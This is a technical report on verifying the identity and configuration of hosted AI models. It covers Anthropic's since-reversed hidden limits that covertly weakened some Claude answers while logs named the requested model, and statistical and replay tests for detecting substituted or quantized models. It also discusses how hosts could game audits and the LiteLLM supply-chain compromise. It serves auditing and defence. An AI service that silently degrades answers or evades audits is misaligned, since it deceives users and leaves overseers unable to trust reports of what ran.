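Models of this class are very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In a biology test, they also beat specialised models at predicting how a genetic change would affect assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill helps with gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. In April, Anthropic had withheld the first model of this class from the public. Defenders and attackers may ask the same questions, so Anthropic set broad limits. It argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better for the user than a refusal.

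Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 could help other companies build AI systems with similar risks but weaker safeguards. The terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) argues that enforcing this rule by technical means avoids helping the developers most willing to break it. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards prevent adversaries from using Claude to improve their own chips.

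*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic gave a separate reason for hiding the limits. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests, which let Anthropic launch sooner and interfere with less harmless work. Consistent with this, when Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

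### The objection from researchers and auditors

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Because of this concentration, a few organisations could be badly affected even though the overall share is small. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic between them, up to 0.03 / 0.1 = 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. If they were heavy users and sent 1% of all traffic, up to 3% of their requests would.

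A researcher whose experiment fails needs to know whether the idea or the code was at fault. If Claude has deliberately given poor help with the code, the researcher may abandon a good idea or publish an unfair comparison between two methods. A refusal is a nuisance, but the researcher knows to get help elsewhere. Because the limits were hidden, nobody in the field could tell which answers were affected, so even the unaffected answers were open to doubt. Someone whose harmless request set off the safeguard by mistake would not have known to complain.

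Goldman (2026) collected criticism from people who disagree about much else in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, was appalled at losing access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, objected that the limits would affect people who develop AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and widen the gap in power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that laboratories use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

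Hyrax warns that a team may be wrong about which model carried out a task. A log of the answering model would show when Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5. Under the hidden limits, however, the log would correctly name Fable 5 even though Anthropic had weakened the answer. A company that had tested Fable 5 before approving it for regulated work could not have learned from a complete audit record that it was getting weakened answers.

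The risks Anthropic describes are a good reason to restrict some requests, but they don't require secrecy. Anthropic chose secrecy to launch quickly with few false positives, and says this was "the wrong tradeoff".

### What changed in June 2026

From that week, Anthropic's apps were to pass flagged AI-development requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. The API, which other companies' programs use, would refuse such requests and give a reason. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and noted the change at the front. Anthropic kept the restriction, though Willison would have preferred it to drop it.

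On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with US export controls. It restored them on 1 July, according to a system prompt that Willison (2026) quotes. The hidden limits therefore probably affected only answers from 9 to 12 June. Anthropic's statement gave clients no way to identify the affected answers, so a careful client would have to review all its work on model development from those days.

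OpenAI had already faced similar complaints about ChatGPT. In September 2025 it began sending some sensitive or emotional messages to a different model from the one the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. A user who didn't ask could miss the switch, whereas Anthropic's apps label the answer automatically.

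| Arrangement | Did the operator approve it? | Did the client know? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude requests misrouted to long-context servers, 2025 | No | No |
| Sensitive ChatGPT messages sent to another model, 2025 | Yes | Only by asking |
| Fable 5 requests passed to Opus 4.8, 2026 | Yes | Yes, from a notice or the API's response |
| Hidden limits on AI development, June 2026 | Yes | Only that such limits existed |

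### What the interfaces report

The apps show a notice when the model switches and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user changes it back. Automatic switching is on by default, but if the user turns it off, a blocked request pauses the conversation, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains. The classifiers also examine files and search results, so an answer may come from Opus even if the user typed nothing sensitive.

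By October 2026, Anthropic was using Opus 5 as the replacement model for biology and chemistry requests and still using Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests. A log that records only "fallback" would not show which of the two had answered.

A program that calls the API gets no replacement model unless its developer asks for one. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that a blocked request returns an HTTP 200 response, the usual code for success. The response gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "frontier_llm". Monitoring that checks only for error codes will miss these refusals.

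The developer can name up to three fallback models in the request, from those Anthropic permits, and the API tries them in order. The client therefore also approves the replacement, and can evaluate Opus 4.8 for its own purposes beforehand.

When a fallback occurs, the "model" field in the response contains the name of the model that produced the returned message. A "fallback" block marks where one model took over from another. The "usage.iterations" field lists every attempt with the model that made it.

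A client that saves only part of the response can credit the wrong model. If a program streams an answer, displaying the text as the model writes it, and a classifier stops Fable 5 halfway, Opus 4.8 continues from the partial text, so two models write the answer. The first message in the stream names Fable 5, and a log that copies the name from there will credit it with the whole answer. The fallback block and the usage record at the end of the stream show the change. Without streaming, the API leaves out the partial text and Opus 4.8 starts from the beginning.

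Counting fallback blocks misses some of the answers written by the fallback model. After a conversation falls back, the API keeps a record for about an hour and normally sends later non-streaming requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model. The answers to those requests have no fallback block because Fable 5 never received them. In a ten-turn conversation that falls back on the third turn, Opus 4.8 may write eight answers, but only the first has a fallback block. The model field and the list of attempts identify the other seven.

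Researchers who publish a score for Fable 5 should state whether fallback was on, because the score may partly measure Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because Opus 4.8 answers when the classifiers trigger. Evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lets researchers name fallback models and records a refusal if every model declines.

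### What a client has to store

To establish months later which model wrote an answer, a client needs to save, for each request:

- the time, a conversation identifier, the model it asked for and any fallback models it named;
- the final model field, and each fallback block with its position in the answer;
- the stop reason and refusal category;
- the full list of attempts.

It should save these for every call to a model, including calls that an AI agent makes while using a tool. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to those calls, so one task may use different models. In June 2026, Anthropic's automatic fallback was unavailable through Amazon Bedrock, Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Developers on those platforms had to retry refused requests from the client, using either an Anthropic add-on or their own code. Developers who write their own retry code have to link each refused request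 to its retry, or the log will show them as two unrelated calls.

The client can't count on Anthropic to keep the evidence, because Anthropic retains traffic to models of this class for 30 days for safety purposes and then deletes it in almost all cases. The client's bills may last longer. Anthropic charges each attempt at the rate of the model that ran it, so the bills could help show how much of the work Opus did, but not which answers it wrote.

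Even with a complete set of these records, the client has to trust Anthropic to report the model's name correctly, and the fields don't identify the safeguards in force. If Anthropic had weakened an answer under the hidden limits, the record would presumably have listed Fable 5 and shown a single attempt and no fallback block, like the record of an ordinary answer from that model. To make such a change traceable, Anthropic would have to include an identifier for the safeguard configuration in each response, as Cesarano and Monperrus propose for filters.

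## Testing a served model by its outputs

A client can test a host's answers instead of relying on the model name the host reports. One answer is seldom enough, because a language model normally picks its tokens at random. The right model can give many different answers to one prompt, and a similar model could have written most of them. The client therefore has to collect a sample of answers and decide whether the claimed model produced them.

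Cai and colleagues state this as a statistical test. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the claimed model answers prompt *x* with text *y*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the probability that the host's service does. The null hypothesis is that *Q* = *P* for every prompt that clients send, and the alternative is that they differ for at least some of them.

A test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a host serving the right model, and its power is the probability that it flags a host serving the wrong one. The tester needs both figures, because a test that never flags any host has a false-alarm rate of zero but also zero power. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 5% is just as useless, since it flags hosts serving the wrong model no more often than hosts serving the right one.

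### Text, benchmarks and token probabilities

Cai and colleagues tried the common methods on a hard case, in which the host serves a lower-precision copy of the claimed model. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version to tell the two apart. The classifiers were correct about half the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time.

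Asking the models what they were didn't help. They usually named their family and developer, but they correctly answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or precision. A host can also instruct one model to claim to be another.

Replacing Llama 3 70B with an 8-bit copy barely changed its benchmark scores. The original scored 78.2% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the copy scored higher, 33.2% against 29.6%. A host can blame a low score on an undisclosed temperature, the setting that controls how random the token choices are. It can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the model it claims to serve.

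Token probabilities are better evidence. Some hosts return the probability that the model gave to each token, and a tester with the same weights can compute the expected values. Cai and colleagues found these probabilities sensitive enough to reveal even quantization, though they also varied a little with the GPU and the serving software. A host can defeat this test by not returning the probabilities. Of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four returned none, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock.

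They consider hardware attestation the most robust option, provided that hosts adopt it and that it covers the weights. In their test of Llama 3 8B on an H100, it reduced the number of tokens produced per second by just under 3% when the server handled 64 simultaneous requests, and by 15% when it handled one at a time.

### Replacing only some of the answers

A host can make detection much harder by using the substitute for only a share *ρ* of requests. If *R* is the substitute's distribution, clients then receive

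*Q* = (1 − *ρ*)*P* + *ρR*, so that *Q* − *P* = *ρ*(*R* − *P*).

The difference the tester is looking for is proportional to *ρ*, the share of answers the host replaces. Cai and colleagues used a test called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two collections of text by how often their tokens agree at each position. The test measures a squared distance, which is proportional to *ρ*². If the host replaces 20% of the answers, the squared distance is 0.2² = 4% of what it would be with full replacement, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many samples to detect it.

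Cai and colleagues found that, without a larger sample, the test's power fell to about 0.05 when an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter model supplied 20% of the answers. That power equals the false-alarm rate they had chosen.

The penalty is smaller if the tester can recognise individual answers from the substitute, because the number of such answers falls only in proportion to *ρ*.

### API-TAIL's count of unlikely answers

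Honest hosts of the same model also differ in the temperature they choose, how many unlikely tokens they exclude, how strongly they penalise repetition, and whether they add their own system prompt. Few document these choices. A tester who compares every host with one reference copy will therefore flag some honest ones. Loosening the threshold until all the honest hosts pass may also let dishonest ones through.

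In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a way to distinguish the effects of a substitute model from those of the host's settings, for testers who have the claimed model's weights but get only text from the host. They reason that the settings shift all of the host's answers together, whereas a substitute adds individual answers that remain odd after the tester corrects for that shift.

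The tester runs the claimed model over each returned answer. At each position *t*, the model gives the actual token a probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal *sₜ*. The model's own probabilities also determine the surprisal to expect at that position, *Hₜ*, and its variance, *σₜ*². The answer's score at temperature *T* is

*z*(*T*) = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*σₜ*²).

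A score near zero means the text is about as surprising as the model's own writing. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, each with an expected surprisal of 1 and a variance of 1. The expected total is 30 and the standard deviation is √30, or about 5.5. If the actual total is 48, the score is (48 − 30) / 5.5, or about 3.3.

The tester tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that the host's settings caused. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3.

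To set the threshold, the tester runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates many honest audits of each. For each configuration, the tester finds the number of odd answers that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, then uses the highest of these numbers as the threshold. On short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200, so the test flags a host with 8 or more odd answers.

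Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses for less than $30, including answers from 26 apparently honest endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B through OpenRouter. They used short answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and longer ones of up to 400 tokens with each host's default settings. In audits of 200 requests, the highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%. That is acceptable for a single audit, but a client that audited that endpoint every month would have about a 58% chance (1 − 0.931¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming independent audits.

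To measure power, the researchers mixed real answers from a substitute with answers they generated from the claimed model. The table gives the power when 10% of the 200 answers came from the substitute.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an independent host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
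| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The power is at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. Mei and colleagues calibrated two older tests, including the one Cai and colleagues had used, on the same range of honest configurations. Neither test then had any power to detect the main substitute for each model from short answers.

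### The substitutes it missed

All three weak results involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. The two models are the same size and write similar text. In an audit of 200 short answers, about 20 come from the substitute, and too few of those look odd to push the count of odd answers past 7. Increasing the sample to 400 requests raises the power from 0.33 to 0.62 for the independent host's copy, and from 0.42 to 0.71 for the developer's.

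Sending more requests doesn't help with long answers from the developer's platform, where the test's power never exceeds 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. Mei and colleagues don't explain this. The platform's settings are probably part of the reason, since the test did detect long answers from the same model on another host. If the older model's answers under those settings are almost never unusual for the newer one, collecting more of them adds almost nothing to the count of unusual answers.

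The test also can't reliably reveal undisclosed quantization, because the list of legitimate configurations includes 8-bit and 4-bit copies.

Omitting settings from that list can also cause false alarms. When Mei and colleagues removed the repetition and presence penalties, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short answers. They also tested a host that openly adds its own system prompt, and flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask the host about its configuration, but weak evidence that the host has changed the weights.

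Mei and colleagues judged the honesty of the 26 hosts by their published details and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting. Nobody verified that the hosts were honest, so one could have been secretly using a close substitute.

### Replaying requests on a trusted copy

The operator of a service has the weights, the approved settings and the requests, so it can rerun a sample of real requests on a trusted copy of the model and compare the outputs. It doesn't have to guess the temperature or allow for an unknown system prompt. The trusted copy must take its settings from the approval record, because copying them from the running server would also copy any mistakes in them.

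Checking whether the two answers match exactly doesn't work, even with random choice turned off. Computers round numbers, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order in which a server adds numbers depends on the GPU, the software and how many other requests it is processing. In some models, other users' requests can also affect which parts of the network process a token. *DiFR* cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times on the same software, always picking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. Special software can remove this variation on one type of hardware, but few large services run on only one type.

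When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The method in *DiFR* avoids this problem by running the trusted copy on the service's answer instead of having it generate its own. At each position, the method computes which token the trusted copy would have picked after the same preceding text. This is also faster than generating an answer, because the model can process all the positions at once.

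For ordinary requests with random choice, the two copies need to share the random seed. Many serving programs give each token *i* a score *ℓᵢ*, add a random number *gᵢ* multiplied by the temperature *T*, and pick the token with the highest total. If the service picked token *c*, the difference is

*δ* = maxᵢ(*ℓᵢ* + *T gᵢ*) − (*ℓ*_c + *T g*_c).

*δ* is zero when both copies pick the same token, small when rounding changes the choice between two nearly tied tokens, and large when the service picks a token that the trusted copy was very unlikely to pick. With matching software and settings, more than 98% of tokens agreed exactly, so the operator averages *δ* over many tokens to find a fault.

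The experiments covered three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, 300 tokens were enough to separate a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly, as measured across all possible thresholds. An operator who can tolerate false alarms in only 1% of batches would want closer to 1,000 tokens. Lower precision in the KV cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for the text so far, was harder to detect and took up to 10,000 tokens.

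On that model, the averaged score failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest baseline included several types of GPU, but it succeeded when the trusted copy used the same hardware and software as the service. However, a trusted copy with the same software also has the same bugs. If Anthropic had replayed Claude's answers on TPUs with the faulty compiler, both copies could have dropped the same tokens. An operator therefore benefits from running one replay on matching machines to detect small departures from the approved configuration, and another on independent software to detect bugs that the matching machines share. The independent replay needs a looser threshold. On the 30-billion-parameter model, Hugging Face's Transformers library differed from vLLM about as much as a lower-precision KV cache did.

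An operator can find faults with far fewer tokens if the service also records a compressed version of the model's internal values. *DiFR* reports that two tokens are then enough to detect a 4-bit copy. However, this record does not show how the service picked its tokens, so checking it would not reveal a fault in that step.

Clients can replay answers from open models too. They usually can't control the host's random seed, but they can set the temperature to zero so that sampling uses no random numbers. In November 2025, *DiFR* tested five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B by sending each one 2,000 prompts at temperature zero. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably accounts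 for much of their difference, so the result doesn't show that either was running a substitute model. A dishonest host could also pass this test by serving the right model only when the temperature is zero.

### Moonshot's checks of companies that host Kimi

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the open Kimi models, tests other companies' hosting of them. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes Kimi K2's performance as "inconsistent across API vendors". *DiFR* cites Moonshot's finding that some hosts' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference.

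The original check, as described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a host a fixed set of prompts in which the model may use tools. It then compares when the model calls a tool, and what each call contains, with answers from Moonshot's own service.

Moonshot released a broader set of six tests with its K2.6 model. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the first checks that the host enforces the required settings, and a host must pass it before the others begin. The other five test for particular kinds of fault. For example, a mathematics test with very long answers can expose KV-cache bugs and quantization losses that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is practical before a release but too slow for hourly monitoring.

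Moonshot found that wrong sampling settings caused many of the low scores its users reported, so it set fixed values for the temperature and one other sampling setting on its own service whenever the model is in thinking mode.

A host can fail these tests even when it serves the right weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who ran Kimi K2's published weights in vLLM and got 218 successful tool calls from about 4,000 requests, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The main cause was a formatting option that vLLM had silently dropped. Without it, the prompt ended before the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued the conversation in plain text. Another bug inserted stray characters into prompts, and a third discarded usable tool calls because their labels had an unexpected format.

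After Moonshot corrected the model's prompt template, the number of successful tool calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 others were still invalid, in some cases because the model had called tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with software that restricts the model to the tools offered, and vLLM had no equivalent. The reference answers therefore depended on Moonshot's software as well as the model, so a host with the correct weights could still fail to match them.

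Moonshot's tests help find such faults, and the company works with the developers of vLLM and other serving programs to fix them. But Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it benefits when other hosts score badly. And because the test prompts are public, a dishonest host could recognise them and use the right model only for those.

### How many requests to sample

An operator who replays a random sample needs to know how large it should be. If a fault affects a share *ρ* of requests, *n* independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − *ρ*)ⁿ. The chance of including at least one affected request is therefore

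1 − (1 − *ρ*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *ρ*). If the replay detects only a fraction *r* of the affected requests, *ρr* replaces *ρ*. The table uses three of the shares Anthropic published for its 2025 routing error.

| Share of requests affected | *n* if the replay recognises all of them | *n* if it recognises half | *n* if it recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
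| 16% | 18 | 36 | 186 |
| 0.8% | 373 | 748 | 3,744 |
| 0.18% | 1,663 | 3,328 | 16,642 |

For common faults, these numbers are small for a service that answers millions of requests. But the samples have to come from the period of the fault. To catch an error that affects 16% of requests for only an hour, the operator needs 18 samples from that hour. Sampling isn't practical for very rare faults. On Vertex AI, the misrouted share was below 0.0004%, so catching the fault would take at least about 750,000 samples. Counting requests in the router's log would find the misrouted ones with much less work.

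The replay may well miss some affected requests. Short answers often contain too few tokens to judge, and a model with a minor fault produces many answers identical to the correct ones.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose the replay wrongly flags 1% of good answers, and a fault affects 0.8% of requests. In a sample of 373, the operator can expect about three bad answers and four false alarms. Even without a fault, a sample of that size would contain at least one false alarm 98% of the time, so a single flagged answer is very weak evidence of a fault. The operator has to look instead for a rise in the share of flagged answers, from 1% to about 1.8%. To keep the chance of wrongly reporting a fault and the chance of missing one both near 5%, the operator needs more than 2,000 samples, even if the replay flags every bad answer.

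Sticky routing makes samples from the same conversation less informative. If routing is completely sticky and 0.8% of conversations go to the wrong server, a client that sends 373 test requests in one conversation has only a 0.8% chance of encountering the fault. With about ten requests in each of 37 conversations, the chance is 26%. To reach 95%, the client needs 373 separate conversations, and the service must not route all of an account's conversations to the same server.

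An operator can cover every replica with fewer requests by sampling each one separately. If one of 200 replicas has loaded the wrong files and all receive equal traffic, random sampling needs 598 requests for a 95% chance of including one from that replica. Sampling one request from each replica guarantees including it with only 200. If an answer looks suspicious, the operator can replay more requests from the same replica to quickly distinguish a real fault from a false alarm.

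### Inputs that nobody sampled

If the operator finds no faults in 1,663 independent samples, and the replay would have detected any that occurred, the operator can be 95% confident that faults affect less than about 0.18% of answers. In a service with ten million requests a day, up to about 18,000 answers a day could still be bad.

Even this limit applies only to the kinds of request in the sample. A test with text prompts could not have found the image-encoding bug that OpenAI fixed in September 2026. If a host substitutes the model for only one customer, or only for prompts in a certain language, a test from another account or in another language may miss it. The service's operator can cover more cases by sampling real traffic from every client and type of input, but the sample may still miss rare inputs.

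Like a digest check, replay can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the approved model. The trusted copy contains it too, so the two copies' outputs will match even on a request that triggers it.

Clients of closed models can't use replay or API-TAIL, because both require the weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for hosts willing to cooperate with an outside auditor. The test uses the summary of the model's reasoning that some services show beside the answer. Before the service opens, the auditor prepares a small addition to each model that makes its summaries favour a secret set of words, and later checks whether a summary contains enough of them. The check applies only to the summary, so if separate systems write the summary and the answer, a host could pass by showing a genuine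 summary beside a substitute model's answer.

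## AI bills of materials and the LiteLLM compromise

A shared model service depends on a lot of software that its operator didn't write, and any of it can go wrong while the model's files stay intact. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes an application's requests to models from many providers. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, and organisations around the world had to find out whether they had installed one. An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system, should make such questions easy to answer.

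### Two malicious releases

The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's automated build system installed and ran without pinning a version. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), a criminal group called TeamPCP published a compromised version of Trivy on 19 March. It could read the credentials in LiteLLM's build environment, including those for publishing on PyPI. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame the unpinned scanner, an environment that all the build steps shared, and the long-lived credentials stored there.

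On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and any secrets in the machine's settings. The code sent what it found to a server outside LiteLLM's control. In 1.82.7, it ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM.

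The incident reports describe stolen credentials and do not mention altered replies. But malicious code in a gateway could also send requests to a different model or rewrite the replies, so any record of what a service runs should include the gateway.

Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch, which uses LiteLLM and first reported the attack to PyPI, gives 46 minutes. Its *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads by the end of that period, when PyPI quarantined the releases at 11:25. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The two counts imply similar rates, roughly 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute, so the sources disagree mainly about the length of the period.

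PyPI controlled the quarantine, so its figure for the duration deserves weight, but it doesn't fit the clock times in the other accounts. With that duration, the period ran from 10:39 to 13:11 if the reported start is right, or from 08:53 to 11:25 if the reported end is right. An operator who searches old logs should cover both periods. LiteLLM advises users to check installations from 10:39 to 16:00, but the search scripts on the same page cover 08:00 to 12:44. Anyone who runs the scripts without changing those hours could miss the last 27 minutes of the later period.

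### How organisations found out

FutureSearch noticed the compromise because a bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until a machine crashed. FutureSearch uses LiteLLM in its own product, but this copy came with a plugin for the code editor Cursor, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Without the bug, its engineer might have had no reason to look for LiteLLM on that machine.

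Other organisations had to search their systems, and LiteLLM asked them to check the version installed on each machine and the logs of their automated builds. The command it recommended for a single machine, "pip show litellm", starts Python, so on a machine with 1.82.8 it would have run the malware again. An organisation that kept a list of its installed software elsewhere could have looked up the version safely.

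Indirect installations were harder to find. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed LiteLLM as a dependency, and 2,054 of them (88%) would have accepted a malicious version:

| Versions of LiteLLM that the package accepted | Packages | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| Any version above a minimum | 1,388 | Yes |
| Versions up to a limit that still allowed the malicious ones | 383 | Yes |
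| Versions up to a limit that excluded them | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

Many developers keep a lock file, which fixes the exact version and hash of each package in their own builds. The lock file doesn't protect people who install the developer's library, because their software chooses versions within the limits the library publishes. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026) lets anyone look up a package and see whether it would have brought in a malicious version. An organisation needs to know which packages it had installed before it can use this tool.

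Some organisations may have learned that their data had been stolen only in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of it. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. Help Net Security describes one set in which an email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but a server name showed that the data came from its subsidiary AdsWizz. Many other files contained passwords but nothing to identify their owner, so some victims may still not know they were affected.

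CloudSEK, another security company, reached a similar number of organisations but stressed that these were exposures, not confirmed break-ins. Corgea (2026) also reports a third company's view that many of these organisations probably lost their data earlier, through Trivy. Such an organisation could search for LiteLLM, find nothing and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

### What a bill of materials records

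The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began with ordinary software and later added fields for AI. The table shows a shortened entry for an invented model that an insurer uses to summarise letters.

| Field | Example | In CycloneDX | In SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | claims-summary 2.1 | A component of type "machine-learning-model" | An AI package |
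| Digest | sha256:4be1… | A hash in the component's entry | A hash attached to the package |
| Parent model | Llama 3.1 8B | An ancestor in the component's pedigree | A "descendantOf" link to the parent's package |
| Datasets | claims-letters-2025 | Part of the model card inside the entry, or a reference from it | A separate dataset package with a "trainedOn" link |
| Software | vLLM, litellm 1.82.6 | Separate components in a dependency list | Separate packages with "dependsOn" links |

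CycloneDX can keep most of a model's description in one entry, which is convenient for reviewing that model. SPDX uses separate entries joined by typed links, and a link can carry start and end dates, which helps show what a system depended on at a particular time. Both formats let the producer declare a list incomplete. Otherwise, a reader might not know whether an empty list means that the model has no dependencies or that nobody looked for them.

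Either format would work for LiteLLM. *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the entry for the attack in the public database OSV, identifies the package as "pkg:pypi/litellm" and the malicious versions as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. If an organisation's bills of materials use the same identifier, a program can compare all of them with that entry in seconds.

### How complete the records are for Hugging Face models

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured how much of this information developers publish in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They collected 2,942,466 public model records from Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads (about 3% of the total), and ran OWASP's bill generator on each one. The generator gathers what it can from the model's repository, writes a CycloneDX file and gives it a completeness score out of 100.

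The score combines five categories: the fields CycloneDX requires, information about the bill and the model's purpose, the model's identity and licence, its model card, and links to outside material such as source code and datasets. A model card is a developer's description of a model's intended use, evaluation and limitations. The researchers left missing information blank to measure the gaps.

All the bills had the required fields, but these form only the minimal structure that identifies a model, so a bill can be valid CycloneDX and still contain little that a buyer needs. Coverage was weak in the model-card and metadata categories, and many bills lacked a meaningful description of the model or any account of its limitations, responsible use or environmental impact.

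The sample probably makes documentation across Hugging Face look more complete than it is, because people are more likely to download well-documented models. But the generator may miss information that a developer put in an unusual place. The score also measures only whether a field has content, not whether the content is true.

A bill with a perfect score would not have helped with LiteLLM, because these bills describe a model as its developer published it. The gateway is part of the system that somebody later built around the model, so the operator has to record it.

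### Checking a bill against the March attack

The insurer could have kept a bill of materials for each system it ran, listing every installed package with its version and the date. It could then have searched for the two versions on the afternoon of 24 March and immediately identified the affected systems. It would have known which machines to isolate and where to begin replacing credentials, but it would still have needed a separate record of which credentials each machine held.

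The same list also helps diagnose ordinary faults. From 4 to 10 July 2026, LiteLLM versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 broke a cost-saving feature for Claude Code users on Amazon Bedrock. Requests kept succeeding, but affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled, according to LiteLLM (2026). A customer could have compared the date its spending rose with the date its LiteLLM version changed.

A bill written in February would still have shown an older, safe version of LiteLLM if the insurer had rebuilt the system at 11:00 on 24 March without pinning the package. If the insurer had rebuilt the system again the next day and replaced the old bill, the new one would correctly have shown a safe version, even though the machine's passwords had already been stolen. The insurer therefore has to create a bill with every build and keep the old ones.

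Leaving out indirect dependencies would have hidden many installations, including the one FutureSearch discovered. But complete lists are long. Cesarano and Monperrus measured 48 open-source projects that an AI system might typically combine, and found 4,664 direct dependencies, which led to 11,508 packages in all. Nobody can maintain a list that long by hand, so a program has to generate it from what was installed.

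A bill of materials for the company's product would not normally cover the Cursor plugin, which was on an engineer's computer. Trivy was a tool in LiteLLM's build system and not part of the package, so a bill for an installed copy of LiteLLM would not normally list it, and the customer could not see the dependency that started the attack.

### The second attack, in October

On 21 October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM again and published malicious version 1.107.0. This time, checking the version number alone would not have found every affected system.

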